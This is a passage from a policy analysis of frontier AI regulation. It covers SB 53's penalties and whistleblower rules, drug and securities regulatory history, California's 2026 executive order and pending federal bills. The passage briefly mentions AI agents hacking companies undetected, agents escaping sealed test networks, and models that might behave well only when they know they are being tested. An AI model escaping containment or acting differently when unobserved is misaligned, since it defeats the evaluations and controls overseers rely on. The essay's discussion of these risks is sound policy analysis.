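| 50% | $500,000 | 2.4 hours | $548m | 110 days |
| 100% | $1m | 4.8 hours | $1.1bn | 219 days |

If disclosure would delay the model by 30 days, hiding the result is worth $150 million. At a 10 percent chance of detection, California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations to make concealment unprofitable. An earlier draft of SB 53 set a maximum penalty of $10 million, which would have offset the gain from avoiding only a two-day delay, even if detection were certain. The European penalty is large enough to matter only if detection is reasonably likely and regulators are willing to impose close to the maximum.

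### Costs beyond the fine

Defenders of small fines can point out that companies have much more to fear than the fine. Volkswagen has spent more than €30 billion on penalties, compensation and repairs. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) found that American companies caught misstating their accounts lost about 7.5 times as much from reputational damage as from legal penalties. If exposure would cost the AI developer $5 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, a 10 percent chance of detection gives an expected loss of $500 million, more than the $150 million it would gain from silence.

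The damage to a company's reputation depends on whom it deceived. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly (2005) studied companies that broke environmental rules and found that their market value fell by about as much as their legal costs, which suggests little or no reputational loss. Customers and lenders avoid a company that cheated them, but they may keep dealing with one that poisoned a river elsewhere. Volkswagen sold more cars than any other manufacturer in 2016, the year after its emissions scandal broke. An AI developer that hid a risk to the general public might also keep most of its customers, unless the risk led to a disaster.

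Private lawsuits have a similar limit. If a developer hides a dangerous test result and nothing goes wrong, shareholders and the public may have no loss to sue over.

Personal liability could deter the people who decide to conceal information, since they can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders. American courts sentenced one Volkswagen engineer to 40 months in prison and a manager to seven years. The acquittal of Boeing's technical pilot shows how hard it can be to hold an individual responsible for a large organisation's failure to disclose. SB 53's fines fall on the company, and the law doesn't require an executive to certify a transparency report personally, as executives must for financial reports.

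All these costs depend on somebody finding out. For events inside an AI company, that will usually require an employee to speak.

### Who may speak up at an AI company

METR summarises the whistleblower rules in California, Illinois and the EU. California protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53 or another law. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

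| | California | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees | Employees | Employees, contractors, shareholders and others with a work connection |
| What they may report | Violations; safety staff may also report catastrophic dangers | Much the same | Breaches of the AI Act |
| Whom they may tell | Government agencies, managers and colleagues with authority to act | The same; for violations, possibly also the press | The company, authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
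| Rewards | None | None | None |

If a marketing employee in California learns that their company skipped a test it had promised in its framework, the law protects them if they report it to the Attorney General. If the same employee believes that a new model could help terrorists, but the company has followed its framework and told no lies, the law would protect only a colleague with safety duties who reported it. An outside contractor who tests the model isn't clearly protected in either case.

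Large developers in California must also set up an anonymous internal channel, update the employee who made the report on the investigation every month, and brief senior leaders every quarter. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits SB 53 with requiring this channel and making companies tell staff about their rights. A company that retaliates faces a state penalty of only $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, although the employee can also sue for damages. European law covers more people, but mainly those with contracts under European law, and many of the leading developers' researchers work in California.

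### The dispute over California's late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, board members and company officers. The legislature removed those protections between 2 and 5 September 2025, days before it passed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned at the time that some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill. The newspaper compared the final version with federal laws for aviation, railways and motor vehicles and found it weaker on every measure, including who is protected and which dangers they can report.

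Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that protecting too many people would let some of them use the law unfairly against companies, and that developers had legitimate trade secrets to protect. Senator Wiener called the law a bold step because it covers dangerous practices that may be legal. The newspaper pointed out that laws in other industries had covered such practices for years.

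SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger in advance, if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, and any employee who reports a broken promise. The newspaper therefore went too far when it wrote that employees are generally protected only after somebody has been hurt. The Institute for Law & AI thinks that most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, though a court may have to decide. Its strongest objection is that an employee reporting a legal but dangerous practice must judge whether it could meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

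Excluding contractors is harder to defend, because developers often hire them to attack models and look for dangerous abilities. Gandhi's concern about trade secrets would justify limiting whom a contractor may tell, but a confidential report to the Attorney General doesn't give secrets to a competitor.

Employees also stay quiet for financial reasons. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told the Senate that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped that practice after press reports in May 2024, but SB 53 doesn't address such agreements. Adding a whistleblower reward to the law would change little with penalties at their current level. A reward of 10 to 30 percent of a $1 million penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, much less than many AI researchers could lose in equity. California would have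 to raise the penalties first, which would also make concealment less profitable for the company.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill some of the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu sponsored a House version. It would protect contractors as well as employees, cover serious security weaknesses as well as violations of law, and stop companies from making staff sign away these rights. An employee who won a case could get their job back and double their lost pay. The bill offers no rewards for reporting, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

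## When disclosure has been followed by approval before sale

Even if fines and whistleblowers made every developer honest, a company could report that its model was dangerous and then sell it anyway. Pre-market approval addresses this by barring sales until a regulator agrees. Supporters of disclosure laws often call them a first step toward stronger rules, while critics fear that legislators will pass one and consider the problem solved. Both have happened in the United States. Over 56 years, drug law moved from requiring honest labels to requiring approval. In securities law, state officials could at first forbid a bad offering, but Congress later chose disclosure instead.

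### From labels to approval in drug law

In 1900 an American company could sell a medicine without saying what was in it. Mrs. Winslow's Soothing Syrup, which parents gave to teething babies, contained morphine. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 required labels to state the amount of morphine, cocaine, alcohol and several other substances, and banned false statements about a drug's contents. By one estimate, sales of medicines containing opiates then fell by about a third.

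The act did not require a medicine to work. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of a man who had sold a worthless cancer treatment, because the act banned false claims about ingredients but not about effects. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes doubted that Congress had meant to set criteria "in regions where opinions are far apart". The next year Congress banned false claims of a cure, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud, so they could not convict someone who sincerely believed that a useless drug worked.

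In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, which no law required it to test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

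A bill to replace the 1906 act had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1938, after the deaths, Congress passed a law that required companies to file evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, sales could begin.

Thalidomide nearly went on sale in the United States under that 60-day deadline. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the drug, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the 60 days. By late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide but few in the United States.

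In 1962 Congress ended automatic clearance, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Congress also required "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that the drug works. The thalidomide scandal concerned safety rather than efficacy, but it won votes for the bill, which Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting largely because of high drug prices. The FDA then reviewed whether the drugs it had cleared on safety alone since 1938 were effective. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31 percent) ineffective.

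Approval also had drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs reaching American patients fell by more than half after the 1962 law, and argued that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. The number fell in other countries too, so the law probably caused only part of the drop.

### From merit review to disclosure in securities law

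In 1911 Kansas began requiring companies to get a permit from the state's bank commissioner before selling shares there. The commissioner could refuse if the business plan was unfair or did not promise a fair return, a practice lawyers call merit review. The first commissioner to apply the law, J. N. Dolley, reported approving fewer than 100 of roughly 1,500 applications. By 1933 every state except Nevada had a securities law, though not all were as strict. Promoters could often avoid these laws by selling through the mail from another state.

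The state laws seem to have done some good. Ashwini Agrawal (2013) compared companies in states that passed them at different times and found that the laws led companies to pay higher dividends, issue more shares and perform better. But Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller (1991) argued that small banks had supported the laws partly to stop share sellers from competing for people's savings.

An early draft of the federal Securities Act would have let officials block an offering by an unsound company. President Franklin Roosevelt did not want the government to appear to guarantee an investment, and the lawyers who rewrote the draft based it on disclosure. The 1933 act left the state laws in place, so many companies had to satisfy both systems. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because officials considered them too risky. In 1996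 Congress overrode state merit review for shares listed on the main national exchanges.

### Why the two histories diverged

| | Drugs | Securities | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Patients and babies harmed by an identifiable product | Investors, many of whom lost money in a general crash | Hacked organisations, but no known mass deaths |
| Measurable endpoint | Survival or recovery in a trial | None before the sale; later profits decide | Clear for an escape from a test network, disputed for overall safety |
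| Agency able to judge | Government chemists and doctors were already testing drugs | Federal officials had no staff to judge thousands of businesses | A small federal testing centre, with few outside evaluators |

A simple animal test would have shown that Massengill's solvent was poisonous. A drug's efficacy is harder to test, but by 1962 researchers had more than a decade of experience with randomised trials. No experiment can show whether a new company's shares are worth their price. The Massachusetts officials were right that Apple was risky, but people who bought and held the shares made large gains.

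Investors, unlike patients, can also protect themselves by spreading their risk. Someone who puts equal amounts into 20 companies loses 5 percent if one fails, while a patient who takes a poisonous drug may die. Investors also choose their risk, whereas most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would never have dealt with the developer. In this respect AI resembles drugs much more than shares, which strengthens the case for approval before sale, although the comparison with drugs is weaker on measurement.

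### California returns to mandatory standards

When governments first debated frontier AI rules in 2023, OpenAI supported licensing for powerful models, according to CSIS. California's SB 1047 would not have required licensing, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Carnegie Endowment researchers found that the controversy over the bill pushed later bills in California, New York and Michigan away from liability and toward published safety protocols. This shift led to California's SB 53 in 2025.

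Newsom changed course within nine months of SB 53 taking effect. On 18 September 2026 he issued the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave state officials until mid-November to advise on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' laboratories;
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
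- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works;
- expanding the definition of a reportable incident to include more cases of lost control.

The order also set deadlines in 2027 for state agencies to carry out California's new laws on AI auditors.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which went further than the order's questions. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, advised the officials who wrote the report.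 The legislature would have to turn most of this into law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

California is now considering the shutdown controls and outside checks that Newsom vetoed two years earlier. The order cites apparent attempts to use AI products to make bioweapons, and AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. It does not cite anything officials learned from SB 53's reports, although Ziosi and colleagues describe a process in which officials would learn from developers' disclosures and improve the law. So far this looks more like 1938, when a visible failure that killed people moved a stalled debate, though the recent incidents caused no deaths.

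### Voluntary federal testing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary federal review that lets developers give officials access to the most capable models 30 days before release, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, objected that companies could still release powerful models without meaningful review, and that the order did not make clear what would happen if a test found a threat.

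Two days later Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, published their draft of the Great American AI Act. In an article for Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the voluntary review an important step but asked whether the law could keep up. Their draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

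Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft in July as the FRONTIER Act. That version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. It would also have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

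### The three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised bill with two proposals that appeared around the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

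| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | One Democrat leads | One Democrat leads | Two Democrats and a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block release |
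| Models used only internally | Not compared | Not compared | Testing before internal deployment too |
| Other main additions | None noted | None noted | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; limits on the growth of capabilities |

The SAFE AI bill would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs had earlier promised civil penalties too, and described the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for states, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other provisions would not take effect for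 18 months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra within three months of each other, so several generations of models could be released before the rules apply.

Congress faced the same choice between blocking and approval for drugs in 1962. An overloaded regulator lets dangerous models through if it must act to stop a release, and delays safe models along with dangerous ones if developers need its approval first. Suppose developers release 40 models a year and each government team can review eight. Five teams could review them all, but three could review only 24. The other 16 would go on sale unexamined under a rule like the 1938 one, whereas under approval they would wait, and the backlog would grow by 16 each year.

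Khan made the same point about OpenAI's plan for a federal law, which would bind developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with releases. Khan suggested that, with roughly five frontier laboratories to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new industry of private assessors. This argument favours SAFE AI's evaluators over the private verifiers in the other two bills, provided Congress pays for enough evaluators. The FDA had a similar shortage of reviewers until 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and hire more staff.

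These proposals face the same January 2027 deadline as the whistleblower bill, but their sponsors can introduce them again in the new Congress.

### Disclosure as the appearance of oversight

Critics of disclosure without standards argue that it reassures the public without making anything safer, and that it uses up the political will for a stronger law. Hashim (2026) makes this second argument in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, about a leaked federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim considers the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thinks it could prevent stronger regulation, even though voters and politicians are unusually open to it.

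The history of drug regulation supports the worry that disclosure laws can falsely reassure buyers. After 1906, manufacturers printed "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" on their packages, and buyers took this to mean that the government had approved the product. Officials eventually banned the phrase. Congress avoided this problem in 1933 by making it illegal to tell investors that federal registration of a security meant approval. SB 53 has no such clause, so a developer could advertise that its model "complies with California's frontier safety law" even though nobody in the state government has judged the model safe.

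The claim that disclosure prevents stronger rules is harder to support. Congress went further than the 1906 act in 1938, and opposition from manufacturers caused much of the delay in the 1930s. In securities, state merit review coexisted with federal disclosure for 63 years and lost most of its force only when Congress overrode the states. A weak federal AI law would therefore do the most damage if it also stopped states from adopting stricter rules, so it is important that none of the three current proposals includes such a provision.

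### Whether early standards would freeze poor measures

Defenders of disclosure reply that nobody yet knows what a good standard would require. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that no existing test can show that a model is safe, so the government should license private verifiers and let them develop the science. Both favour more than disclosure but would let verifiers set many of the standards.

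The history of drug regulation partly supports them. If Congress had demanded proof of efficacy in 1906, companies would probably have supplied testimonials from doctors, and the FDA might have spent decades defending drugs it had approved on that basis. But the 1938 act required "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" without specifying the tests, so the FDA could demand better methods as scientists invented them. A law can require safety and let an agency decide how to measure it, as SAFE AI would. Disclosure laws can also fix a measure in statute, as SB 53 did by including a threshold of 10^26 operations in its definitions.

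The kind of evidence disclosure produces also matters. The FDA could not tell from the labels required in 1906 whether a drug was safe or worked. The safety files required from 1938 were much more useful, because companies had to run tests and show the results to government scientists who could question them. Kelsey could resist Richardson-Merrell because that system already existed. Federal officials, by contrast, have more than 90 years of company data from securities filings and have used it mainly to refine the filing requirements.

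SB 53 is closer to the 1906 labels, since developers choose their own tests and the state has no power to demand the underlying data. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a federal testing programme more like the 1938 files, partly to give Congress "the empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to regulate AI. Compulsory tests that officials can examine are a better way to build evidence for later standards than reports in which each company describes its own tests.

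The fear of freezing poor measures also applies much less to some standards than to others. A regulator can check whether a developer can shut down a running model within a set time, or whether agents in a sealed test can reach the internet. Failures are easy to recognise, and the events of July 2026 showed that developers' assurances were not enough. It is harder to decide how much help with biology is too much, or whether a model will behave well when it knows nobody is testing it. These questions are closer to the regions Holmes described, where opinions are far apart.
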